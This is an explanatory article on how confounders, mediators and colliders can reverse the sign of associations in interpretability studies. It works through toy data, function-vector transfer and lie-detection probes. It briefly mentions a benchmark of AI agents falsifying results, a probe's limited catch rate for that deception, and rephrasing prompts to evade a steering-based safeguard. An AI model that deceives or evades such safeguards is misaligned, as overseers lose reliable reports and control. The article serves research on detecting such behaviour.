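# Confounding and sign reversals in interpretability claims about neural networks

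## How an association changes sign when another variable is held fixed

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A large language model contains billions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by a person, so researchers have to infer what any part of the network represents. They mostly do this by making comparisons, such as between the network's internal states on true and false sentences, or between the scores that long and short answers receive.

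Two quantities can rise together across a whole dataset but move in opposite directions when the researcher holds a third fixed. Statisticians have known this since the end of the nineteenth century, mostly from medicine and social science, and the arithmetic is the same when the data come from a neural network.

### What researchers measure in a network

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Each layer applies a function to the previous layer's vectors, so an activation is the result of earlier computation and an input to later computation.

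A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts some property from a network's activations. The researcher fits a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* to labelled examples, then computes the score *w·a + b* for each activation *a*. Probing does not change the network, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens probes to thermometers. A typical claim is that a middle layer encodes whether a sentence is true. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length could be extracted from a layer. High probe accuracy does not show that the network uses the information, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

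The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a lie probe gives two lies 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four pairings of a lie with an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification, but the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs when its threshold was set for a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, and 18.9% at a 1% rate.

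Researchers can change a network's output by replacing its activations *a* with *a + αv*, where *v* is a direction called a steering vector and *α* is the strength. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) describes a user study in which participants rated the emotional intensity of texts across six emotions and eight steering strengths, and concludes that steering amplifies the target emotion.

A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train or evaluate a language model. Someone who finds that longer responses get higher scores may claim that greater length raises the score.

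Attribution scores how much an input feature or internal component contributed to an output. LIME, a widely used method, perturbs the input around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results. A resulting claim might be that the word "refund" pushed an email towards the spam folder. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) also lists training data as a target for attribution. Researchers also intervene on components directly. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution or replace it with a reference value. In activation patching, they replace an activation from one run with the corresponding one from another.

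### Six points that slope both ways

This example uses six invented chatbot responses, where *x* is the length in hundreds of words and *y* is the score from a reward model. Group A contains the points (1,5), (2,6) and (3,7), and group B contains (6,1), (7,2) and (8,3). Within each group, the score is one point higher for every extra hundred words, so the slope is +1.

Now pool them. The mean of *x* is 4.5 and the mean of *y* is 4.

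| Point | *x* − 4.5 | *y* − 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,5) | −3.5 | 1 | −3.5 |
| (2,6) | −2.5 | 2 | −5.0 |
| (3,7) | −1.5 | 3 | −4.5 |
| (6,1) | 1.5 | −3 | −4.5 |
| (7,2) | 2.5 | −2 | −5.0 |
| (8,3) | 3.5 | −1 | −3.5 |

The products sum to −26, the squared deviations of *x* to 41.5, and those of *y* to 28. The least-squares slope is therefore −26/41.5 = −0.63, and the correlation is −26/√(41.5 × 28) = −0.76. An analyst with only the pooled data would report, with some confidence, that this reward model penalizes length.

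In Simpson's paradox, an association in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups that make up the data. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) traces the effect to Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903. Edward Simpson's paper followed in 1951, and all three described associations that disappear. Cohen and Nagel noted a full change of sign in 1934, and Blyth added the word "paradox" in 1972.

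The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reprints Simpson's medical example of 52 patients. The recovery rate is 50% for both treated and untreated patients. But among men it is about 61% with treatment and 57% without, and among women it is about 44% with treatment and 40% without.

In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probability of a reversal was at most about 3%. This is only weakly reassuring, because researchers can split real data along many dimensions, and a prompt dataset built from templates is very different from a random table.

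### The omitted-variable formula

The size of the distortion has an exact expression. Write *z* for the variable that the pooled analysis leaves out, here 0 for group A and 1 for group B. The "long" regression includes it:

*y = a + βx + γz + e*

A second regression predicts the omitted variable from *x*:

*z = c + δx + u*

Substitute the second line into the first and collect terms:

*y = (a + γc) + (β + γδ)x + (γu + e)*

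Least squares makes both leftovers, *u* and *e*, uncorrelated with *x*. The last line is therefore the "short" regression of *y* on *x* alone, with slope *β + γδ*. The slope without the control equals the slope with it, plus the omitted variable's coefficient times that variable's slope on the predictor. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives this proof and calls the result Cochran's formula. Econometricians call it the omitted-variable bias formula.

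On the six points, group A lies on the line *y = x* + 4 and group B on *y = x* − 5, so *β* is 1 and *γ* is −9. Regressing the group label on length gives a slope of 7.5/41.5 = 0.181. The formula gives 1 + (−9)(0.181) = −0.63, which matches the direct calculation.

For the sign to reverse, *γδ* must have the opposite sign to *β* and be larger in size. If either *γ* or *δ* is zero, the pooled slope equals *β*. With these lengths, the pooled slope is negative only if the gap between the two lines exceeds 5.5 points. Raising group B to narrow the gap to 5 points makes the pooled slope +0.10, which is misleadingly small but has the same sign as the slope within each group.

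The formula holds for any numbers, including numbers with no causal relation between them, so algebra alone does not make *β* the "true" slope. *β* is the true effect only if the long regression is the right model. Ding makes a similar point about the phrase "holding constant". A regression that controls for *z* subtracts from *x* the part that *z* predicts and uses the remainder, without anyone having held *z* fixed in the world.

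### Confounder, mediator, collider

Whether to control for a variable depends on how it came to be related to the other two. We can distinguish the possibilities by drawing small diagrams with arrows from cause to effect.

**Confounder (x ← z → y).** A confounder z influences both x and y, which creates or distorts the association between them. Suppose that group B consists of medical questions, which draw long answers, and that the reward model gives medical answers lower scores whatever their length. Subject then influences both length and score. Comparing answers within a subject removes the distortion, so the within-group slope of +1 is the effect of length.

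Confounders can also arise inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of activations at one layer that accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. Earlier layers may encode another concept that affects both those activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal just as accurately even if they had no influence on it.

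A **mediator** *z* lies on the route by which *x* affects *y* (*x → z → y*). Controlling for *z* blocks that route, leaving only the part of the effect that travels by other routes instead of the total effect. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, with department as the mediator. About 44% of male and 35% of female applicants were admitted, but most departments showed no significant bias against women. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) gives a toy version with 26 applicants. History admits 1 of 5 men and 2 of 8 women, and geography admits 6 of 8 men and 4 of 5 women. Women have a higher admission rate than men in both departments but a lower rate overall (6 of 13 against 7 of 13), because more of them applied to history, which rejects most applicants.

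Sex influences the choice of department, and department influences admission. The admission rates within departments and the overall rates are both correct, and which to use depends on the question. Testing whether admissions committees treated women unfairly requires comparing men and women within departments. The overall rates show how an applicant's sex affected the chance of admission by any route, including the choice of department.

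A **collider** (x → z ← y) is an effect of both variables. The uncontrolled comparison is the correct one here, because controlling for a collider can create an association between unrelated variables. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, uses the example of hospital patients. If either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put a person in hospital, then among patients, having one makes the other less likely. The effect can be large. If we repeatedly toss two coins and discard every toss in which both land heads, then in the remaining tosses, heads on the first coin guarantees tails on the second, while tails on the first leaves the second at fifty-fifty.

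Holding a collider fixed can also flip a sign. Let *z* be the sum *x + y*. At any fixed value of *z*, *y* equals *z − x*, so the slope is −1 even if *y* rises steeply with *x* in the full data. Analysts of neural networks can cause the same problem by filtering a dataset. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that is harmful or oddly formatted. An analyst who keeps only the refused prompts will find harmfulness and odd formatting negatively related, although they are not negatively related among prompts in general.

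A change in the estimate after adding a control does not show that the control is a confounder, as *On the definition of a confounder* (2013) explains. Controlling for a collider also changes the estimate, and in that case the estimate without the control was the unbiased one. *Regression and Causality* (2020) notes that conditioning on a confounder blocks a path between the two variables, whereas conditioning on a collider opens one.

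### Why the same table supports opposite answers

The same twelve numbers for the six responses could have a different causal explanation. In this version, the chatbot has a length limit of 500 words, and group B contains the responses that exceeded it, which the reward model received cut off in mid-sentence. Length now causes truncation, and truncation causes a low score, so the group label is a mediator instead of a confounder. Increasing response length from 200 words to 700 should therefore lower the reward from 6 to 2. The pooled trend has the right direction for this change, and the +1 applies only to changes that stay on one side of the limit.

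Pearl makes the argument with a table of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug.

| | Recovered with drug | Recovered without drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug looks harmful among men and among women, but beneficial when the two groups are combined. Each figure in the bottom row is a weighted average of the figures above it, and the two columns use different weights because three quarters of the drug takers are men, compared with one quarter of the rest. Taking the drug is therefore evidence that a patient is a man, and since men recover more often than women with or without the drug, it is also evidence of recovery.

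A doctor wants to know what fraction of patients would recover if everyone took the drug. Pearl writes this with a "do" operator, P(recovery | do(drug)), to distinguish it from P(recovery | drug), the recovery rate among people who happened to take it. Because sex influences who takes the drug and the drug doesn't change anyone's sex, we weight the recovery rates for men and women by their shares of the whole population, which is half men and half women. This gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% with the drug and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% without it, so the drug lowers the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

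Suppose the rows of the table separated patients with low and high blood pressure after treatment, instead of men and women. Of the 40 patients who took the drug, 30 ended up in the favourable row, compared with 10 of the 40 who did not, and this is presumably how the drug works. Holding blood pressure fixed would leave that benefit out of the estimate. If nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, the bottom row gives the drug's effect, an increase of ten percentage points in the recovery rate.

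Pearl's general rule is the back-door criterion. A set of controls is adequate for estimating the effect of *x* on *y* if no control is an effect of *x* and the controls together block every path from *x* to *y* that begins with an arrow into *x*. Applying the criterion requires a causal diagram, which cannot be determined from the data alone because the confounder and mediator diagrams can generate the same table. Lindley and Novick had shown in 1981 that no statistical criterion can determine which table to use, though they avoided causal language.

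Controlling for more variables is not automatically safer. Pearl constructs a diagram with five background variables in which controlling for each additional variable can reverse the association. The correct answer comes alternately from the finer and the coarser data.

In a linear model, conditioning can reverse the sign of an association only if more than one path joins the two variables. Peña (2020), in *Towards Conditional Path Analysis*, proved that when a single path joins them and contains no collider, conditioning can shrink their covariance but cannot change its sign.

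Assigning the drug by coin toss in an experiment makes sex and treatment independent, apart from chance. This sets *δ* in the omitted-variable formula to zero and removes the bias, even if nobody has measured sex or considered it as a confounder. Interpretability researchers are in a better position than most doctors to do experiments, since they can overwrite an activation and run the network again. They often don't, and instead base a causal claim on a probe result. An estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure, and Joshi and colleagues separate two: whether a concept is decodable, and how the output changes when someone perturbs it.

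### Reversals with no confounder

Some philosophers think this account relies too heavily on causes. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the example of two bags of marbles. In the first, 90% of the big marbles and 80% of the small ones are red. In the second, the figures are 33% and 10%. When the bags are combined, 56% of the big marbles are red, compared with 70% of the small ones. This result is surprising even though the example involves no treatment or causal question. They conclude that the paradox is fundamentally a mistake about ratios. In their survey of university students, only 12% recognised that the inequalities in the parts place no constraint on the whole.

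In *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, Dong, Cai and Zhao accept the example but doubt its importance. The example needs a strong association between size and bag. They calculate that chance alone would produce an imbalance that large less than one time in a million. If somebody sorted the marbles into the bags by size and colour, the bag is a collider and the causal analysis applies after all.

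Their own counterexamples are harder to dismiss, because they fall outside even a broad definition of "confounding" that covers mistakes about mediators and colliders as well as common causes. One uses total cholesterol, which is the sum of a harmful kind, LDL, and a protective kind, HDL. In their invented data, half of the people with low totals and half of those with high totals develop heart disease. Among people with low HDL, the rates are 57.1% for low totals and 61.5% for high ones, and among people with high HDL they are 40% and 44.4%. Total cholesterol is therefore associated with heart disease only when HDL is held fixed. HDL is a part of total cholesterol rather than a cause of it, so it doesn't fit any of the three diagrams. The mistake is treating the total as a single cause, when a higher total can mean more of the harmful LDL or more of the protective HDL.

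In another of their cases, selfish animals average more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups, 4 against 3 in one and 2 against 1 in the other. Overall, the selfish animals average fewer, 2.4 against 2.6, because chance put most of the altruists in the more fertile group.

Pearl's rule for choosing controls still holds for causal questions despite the objection, but it relies on two assumptions that need checking. The first is that the sample is large enough for accidental associations to average out, which may not be true of fifty handwritten prompts. The second is that the variable is a single thing. Probe scores raise the same problem as the cholesterol case, because a probe score is a weighted sum of many coordinates of an activation, and two interventions that raise it equally may affect the network very differently.

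### Four sources of a changed sign

In work on networks, four different situations produce a changed sign, and they call for different remedies.

The six points are an example of pooling. Groups of inputs, models or layers have different baselines, and these differences outweigh the relation within each group. When the grouping variable is a confounder, the remedy is to compare within groups.

The same arithmetic applies to correlated predictors within one regression. A feature can correlate positively with the outcome but have a negative coefficient once a related feature enters the model. When the added feature strengthens or reverses the first one's coefficient, statisticians call this suppression. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, treat suppression and Simpson's paradox as one "reversal paradox" that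 looks different depending on whether the variables are categories or continuous measurements. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, replied that the equivalence is unsurprising and does not solve the practical problem, because which variables to adjust for is a causal question. Arah is right about that, but the equivalence is still useful because the omitted-variable formula covers both situations, so a reader can ask for the same two quantities, *γ* and *δ*, in either.

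An average effect can have the wrong sign for some inputs even when the estimate is unbiased. Suppose a steering vector raises some behaviour by 2 points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other 40. The average effect is +0.8, which randomisation would confirm, but the effect is negative for 40% of the prompts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such interactions from Simpson's paradox, in which the sign changes in every subgroup. Adjusting the average for a control variable does not solve the problem here, so the researcher has to report the spread of effects or find out which inputs have positive effects and which have negative ones.

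Labels that coincide in the training data are the hardest of the four. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together, a method cannot recover either one separately. In the notation above, *z* is then an exact function of *x*, the leftover *u* is zero everywhere, and any division of the total between *β* and *γ* fits equally well. A probe trained on such data may learn the wrong label and still score perfectly. If it does, it will rank every pair backwards on new data where the two labels are opposed, and its AUROC will drop from 1 to 0. Collecting more examples of the original kind would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to write examples in which one label changes and the other does not.

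## Similar steering vectors that seemed to transfer worse, and other pooled correlations

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a model will usually continue with "small", although nobody has stated the rule. A function vector is a steering vector that stands in for those examples. To make one, a researcher runs the model on prompts with worked examples and on the same inputs without them, and records the activations at one layer and token position. The function vector is the difference between the averages:

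*v* = (mean activation with examples) − (mean activation without examples)

Adding *v* while the model reads a bare prompt should make it answer as if it had seen the examples.

Researchers have mostly tested function vectors on the wording they came from. If steering works only on that wording, a user could escape a steering-based safeguard by rephrasing the request. Nadaf, a researcher at the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Dharwad, therefore took vectors from one prompt template and tested them on others. A template is a fixed wording with a slot for the input, such as "The opposite of {X} is" or "antonym({X}) =".

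Nadaf also wanted to know whether the cosine similarity between vectors could predict the result. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If two templates yield vectors with a similarity close to 1, we would expect either vector to work in place of the other.

### A trend made by two broken tasks

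The first study, a blog post by Nadaf, used the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and the instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions. It tested three tasks: giving a word's antonym, capitalising a word, and rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment. Each task had eight templates, which make 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs. Testing every pair at 16 layers gives 2,688 combinations of pair and layer per model across the three tasks. For each combination, Nadaf recorded the cosine similarity between the two templates' vectors and the transfer accuracy, which is the share of correct answers when one template's vector steers the model on the other template.

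The pooled correlation between vector similarity and transfer accuracy was −0.572 in the base model and −0.361 in the instruct model. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that more similar vectors transfer worse. Nadaf almost wrote a paper about this pattern before splitting the data by task.

| Task | Accuracy on own template, base | Correlation, base | Accuracy on own template, instruct | Correlation, instruct |
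|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.573 | −0.152 | 0.649 | +0.263 |
| Capitalising | 0.000 | −0.099 | 0.111 | +0.010 |
| Sentiment | 0.021 | +0.253 | 0.059 | +0.066 |
| All pairs | | −0.572 | | −0.361 |

The differences in the accuracy columns explain the trend. The capitalising and sentiment vectors hardly ever worked, even on the template they came from, so there was little effect to transfer. They also tended to resemble one another. The antonym vectors worked more than half the time and were less alike. A line fitted to both groups together therefore slopes downwards, whatever the trend within each group.

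In the notation of the omitted-variable formula, let *z* be 1 for antonym pairs and 0 for the rest. Antonym pairs transfer better, so *γ* is positive, and they are less similar, so *δ* is negative. The product *γδ* is therefore negative, and here it outweighs the slopes within the tasks.

The 448 base-model pairs with a similarity above 0.8 give a rough idea of the imbalance. Of these, 438 had a transfer accuracy below 40%: 250 sentiment pairs, 178 capitalising pairs and only 10 antonym pairs. The 10 pairs that did better were almost certainly antonym pairs too. If so, about 20 of the 896 antonym pairs (2%) were this similar, compared with 428 of the other 1,792 (24%), and half of those 20 antonym pairs transferred. Across all the base-model pairs, similarity predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.855, but mostly because it indicated which task a pair belonged to.

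Nadaf calls this a textbook Simpson's paradox. That fits the instruct model, in which no task has a negative correlation. In the base model, two of the three tasks still have a negative correlation, so the trend mostly fades instead of reversing. Among antonyms, similarity accounts for about 2% of the variance in transfer accuracy (0.152²), compared with 33% in the pooled data (0.572²). The capitalising correlation of −0.099 is weak evidence because it must come from a few stray successes. If every transfer had scored zero, there would be no correlation to compute.

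Each within-task figure still pools 16 layers, and layers differ in both how similar their vectors are and how well steering works. Nadaf therefore split the base-model data again, into 48 combinations of task and layer with 56 pairs in each. The correlation was significantly positive in nine combinations, significantly negative in one and not significant in 38. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in each direction across 48 tests, so the single negative result is not evidence that similar vectors transfer worse.

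The pooled correlation's p-value, below 10⁻²³³, overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if the 2,688 pairs were independent, when each vector appears in 14 of them. More importantly, the trend came from differences between tasks, and there were only three tasks. Adding more templates or layers would have made the p-value even smaller without making the conclusion more reliable.

Another comparison in the post has the same weakness. The instruct model had only 70 pairs that were highly similar but failed to transfer, compared with 438 in the base model. Nadaf points out that the instruct model had fewer highly similar pairs to begin with (72, compared with 448), and that they failed at nearly the same rate (97.2%, compared with 97.7%). The post concludes that instruction training didn't change the underlying failure. I don't think the rates can support that, because at least 428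 of the 448 base-model pairs came from tasks whose vectors never worked.

 This comparison says little about vectors that work.

### Twelve tasks in place of three

The first study covered only three tasks. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, repeated the test with 12 tasks on six models: the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The new tasks included forming plurals, naming capital cities and translating words into Spanish. Each vector came from 15 inputs, which the model saw once after five worked examples and once alone. There were again 56 template pairs per task, or 672 per model and 4,032 in total. The tasks in the first study had shared similar wordings, so this time Nadaf wrote separate templates for each task.

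The strong negative correlation disappeared in both Llama models. The table below also shows a regression that predicts transfer accuracy from the task, then adds cosine similarity as a second predictor.

| Model | Pooled correlation | Variance explained by task | Extra variance explained by similarity | Slope on similarity, task held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | +0.013 | 0.402 | 0.009 | +0.153 |
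| Llama instruct | +0.070 | 0.512 | 0.011 | +0.235 |
| Gemma base | +0.058 | 0.527 | 0.003 | +0.131 |
| Gemma instruct | +0.126 | 0.563 | 0.010 | +0.171 |
| Mistral base | −0.199 | 0.527 | 0.006 | +0.191 |
| Mistral instruct | −0.187 | 0.585 | 0.002 | +0.118 |

The task explains 40% to 59% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and similarity adds at most 1.1 percentage points. The slope for similarity is positive in all six models but small, with accuracy one or two percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity. Nadaf's conclusion that similarity does not help predict transfer once the task is known is therefore slightly too strong.

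The sign still reverses in both Mistral models. Nadaf attributes this to easy tasks such as plurals having similar vectors and transferring well, while hard tasks have vectors of varying similarity and transfer badly. But that pattern would push the pooled slope upwards. For the pooled slope to be negative when the slope within tasks is positive, the tasks that transfer better must have less similar vectors on average. Spelling a word backwards is probably one of the tasks responsible. Averaged over the six models, the vectors from its different templates point in more similar directions than those of any other task, yet steering with them produced the right answer only 3% to 4% of the time on Mistral.

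Some individual tasks also have sizeable negative correlations. The largest, −0.51 in base Llama, is for naming the category a thing belongs to. Nadaf attributes this to a floor effect, since the vectors for this task averaged only 8.5% accuracy on their own templates. A floor effect can't fully explain it, because base Mistral has a correlation of −0.46 on the same task with 31.5% accuracy. In base Llama, one template reached 40% accuracy while the other seven stayed at or below 14%. If that template's vector pointed away from the other seven, the first study's pattern would recur within a single task.

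On the practical question, the vectors transferred well. Among tasks whose vectors worked at all, moving to a different template cost between 2 and 6 percentage points of accuracy on average. (The paper's main finding is that function vectors can steer a model to answers that a standard decoding tool cannot find in its activations.)

### Whether to drop the tasks that failed

After the first study, Nadaf recommended excluding a task from any transfer analysis unless its vectors exceed 50% accuracy on their own templates. The follow-up used a 10% threshold for its causal experiments but kept all 12 tasks in the correlations. Excluding tasks this way comes close to selecting cases by their outcome, because accuracy on one template is closely related to accuracy on the next. It still seems sensible to exclude failures when the question is what makes a working vector transfer.

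Removing a whole task changes the pooled correlation and the range of tasks that the conclusion covers, but it cannot change the correlation within any remaining task. In the first study, a 50% threshold leaves only antonyms, so the pooled correlation becomes the antonym correlation.

Removing individual vectors within a task is riskier. Suppose two pairs with a similarity of 0.2 have transfer accuracies of 0 and 0.4, while two pairs with a similarity of 0.8 have accuracies of 0.3 and 0.7. The average accuracies are 0.2 and 0.5, which gives a slope of 0.5. If the analyst discards the pair that scored zero, the averages become 0.4 and 0.5 and the slope falls to 0.17. Filtering on the source template's accuracy is a milder version of this, though perhaps only slightly milder, because that accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with transfer accuracy in the follow-up.

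The choice of threshold also matters, since capitalising scored 11.1% in the first study's instruct model and would pass a 10% bar but fail a 50% one. Results for the same task and model can also change between studies. Capitalising scored zero in base Llama in the first study, and Nadaf suggested that a model which reads tokens instead of letters may not represent the operation as a single direction. In the follow-up, the same model averaged 41% on the task, with 90% for the template "The uppercase version of {X} is" and zero for "{X} in uppercase is". An analyst who had dropped capitalising as unsteerable would have mistaken a problem with the prompts or the method for a fact about the model.

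Keeping every task and controlling for task avoids most of these difficulties. The correlation then shows whether a more similar vector will transfer better once someone has chosen a task. The pooled correlation instead measures whether similarity predicts success for a pair drawn at random from this particular collection of tasks. In the first study, high similarity predicted failure, which was true of that collection but of little use elsewhere.

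Dropping failures also hides how common they are. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, and found that many did not improve and some got worse. An analysis restricted to vectors that work should therefore report how many vectors it excluded.

### Choosing a language to learn from

The hidden grouping variable was the task in the function-vector studies, but it can also be the model. Developers who lack labelled text in one language often train a multilingual model on another and hope the skill carries over. They want to predict which source language will work best without training on all of them.

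Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, tested this with 12 African languages and three multilingual models. For each pair of languages, they measured how closely a model's internal vectors for a sentence matched those for its translation. Their "cosine gap" is the average similarity between translations minus the average similarity between all pairs of sentences, which adjusts for a model's tendency to give all sentences similar vectors. They then trained each model to recognise names and dates in the source language and tested it on the target language. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed entities and false ones.

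| Model | Average cosine gap | Average F1 | Rank correlation between gap and F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriBERTa | 0.035 | 0.35 | +0.60 |
| AfroXLM-R | 0.010 | 0.55 | +0.37 |
| Serengeti | 0.004 | 0.52 | +0.51 |
| All 396 results | | | −0.18 |

Anyone who relied on the pooled figure would choose source languages that the model aligns poorly with the target. The pooled correlation is negative because AfriBERTa has by far the largest gaps and the lowest scores. A gap of 0.01 is low for AfriBERTa and high for Serengeti, so raw gaps are not comparable across models.

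A developer who has already chosen a model needs the within-model figure, but that figure covers 132 ordered pairs of languages, so it mixes the choice of source with the difficulty of the target. Some targets are easier whatever the source, with scores 25% to 27% higher on languages that had been in the model's original training data. The developer has to rank 11 possible sources for one target, which Idris and colleagues tested directly. The source with the largest gap was the best choice for 50% of targets with AfriBERTa, 25% with AfroXLM-R and 33% with Serengeti, compared with 9% for a random guess. With 12 targets, those percentages are only six, three and four languages, so the differences between models are uncertain, but the measure does seem to help.

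Comparing across models is reasonable when the question is which model will transfer best. The three averages above contain almost no information about that, however many language pairs went into them. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, used 21 models from five families and gave each model one overall transfer score. One of their measures, how often the five nearest neighbours of each token's activation come from other languages, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer.

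Model families differ in architecture and training data, so family could confound the correlation. Holmström and colleagues checked this by shuffling the transfer scores only among models of the same family, 10,000 times, and counting how often the shuffled data matched the real correlation. This removes any contribution from differences between families. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure held up in this test and after controlling for model size. The association for an alternative measure, which correlates the activity of individual neurons across languages, was due to differences between families.

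### Difficult examples or difficult languages

Pooling can also hide a relationship. In *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, Ogunade (2026) studied a way to save computing power by running a model that needs little compute on every input and a more demanding model only on inputs likely to benefit. Ogunade tested whether some statistic of a network's activations could identify those inputs. The test set had 9,000 examples in 15 African languages, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

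Two of the statistics describe how the activations of a text's tokens are spread out. Angular dispersion measures how much their directions vary. It is 1 minus the length of the average of the token vectors, each first rescaled to length 1, so it is zero when all the tokens point the same way. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions the tokens occupy. It equals exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of the variation along the *i*-th principal direction, so it equals *k* when the variation is spread evenly over *k* directions.

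Ogunade measured the benefit of the expensive model both as the increase in the probability of the correct label and as the change in whether the answer was correct. All the correlations control for the cheap model's confidence, the length of the text and how finely the tokeniser split its words.

| Statistic | Measure of benefit | Pooled correlation | Correlation within languages |
|---|---|---|---|
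| Angular dispersion | Gain in probability | +0.296 | +0.061 |
| Effective rank | Gain in probability | −0.009 | −0.127 |
| Effective rank | Change in correctness | +0.050 | −0.027 |

For angular dispersion, 76% of the variance lies between languages, so most of the pooled correlation arises because languages with widely dispersed activations gain more from the expensive model. The statistic could still help a system that receives text in unknown languages, by acting as a crude language detector. A system that knows the language could use the language directly, and would get only the +0.061 from angular dispersion.

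Effective rank has the opposite problem. Its pooled correlation with the gain in probability is almost zero, but it has the strongest association of any statistic when language is held fixed. An analyst who screened statistics by their pooled correlations would therefore discard it. The correlation in the third row changes sign, but this is weak evidence of a reversal because the −0.027 is indistinguishable from zero after correction for the 27 statistics that Ogunade tested (*p* = 0.28).

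The masking of effective rank is harder to explain than the inflation of angular dispersion. Differences between languages account for only 4% of the variance in effective rank and 12.6% of the variance in the gain in probability. For an ordinary correlation, differences between language averages could then contribute at most √(0.040 × 0.126) = 0.07, too little to turn −0.127 into −0.009. A possible explanation is that the 4% describes the raw statistic, whereas the correlations use what is left after subtracting the effects of text length and the other controls. Language may account for a larger share of that remainder.

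Ogunade hoped to find a general rule that pooling inflates a statistic's correlation more when more of the statistic's variance lies between languages. The relationship was strong for the statistics from one model (+0.917) but weak for those from two others (+0.133 for each), and Ogunade dropped the claim. The omitted-variable formula suggests why such a rule would be unreliable. The distortion is a product, *γδ*, and the share of variance between languages bears only on *δ*; it doesn't measure whether the languages also differ in how much they gain.

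Even within languages, the association was too weak to save computing power without losing accuracy. The effective-rank correlation of −0.127 accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the probability gain, and the system's accuracy depends on whether answers change from wrong to right. Ogunade tried several selection rules in the 11 languages where the low-compute model beat chance. When the system could send 60% of inputs to the high-compute model, the best rule reached 54.5% accuracy, compared with 57.7% for using the high-compute model every time. A perfect selector would have reached 68.8%.

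## Lie-detection probes tested where truth is separated from likelihood, persona and compliance

Developers want to detect when a language model states something false that it had the information to get right. A common approach is to train a probe on activations from true and false sentences, then apply it to the model's own answers. Researchers train on simple sentences, such as ones about which country a city is in, because nobody disputes the labels. But in sentences like these, truth correlates with other properties, and a probe can learn any mixture of truth and those properties.

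### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell. Their version was a small neural network instead of a linear classifier and took its input from Meta's LLaMA 30b. They trained it on topics such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested it on scientific facts and on negated facts, where "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

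| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The wider training added the affirmative facts themselves and 550 negated sentences about companies, but the probe still did little better than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being commonly believed, easy to verify online, or "true and contains no negation". The last of these can't explain the third column, because a probe for it would label every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% requires a property that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones.

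The correlation between a sentence's truth and its likelihood can change sign when the sentence is negated. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured how strongly truth correlated with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave each sentence. The correlation was +0.85 for sentences about city locations and −0.63 for their negations. For sentences about Spanish translations and their negations, it was +0.95 and −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false.

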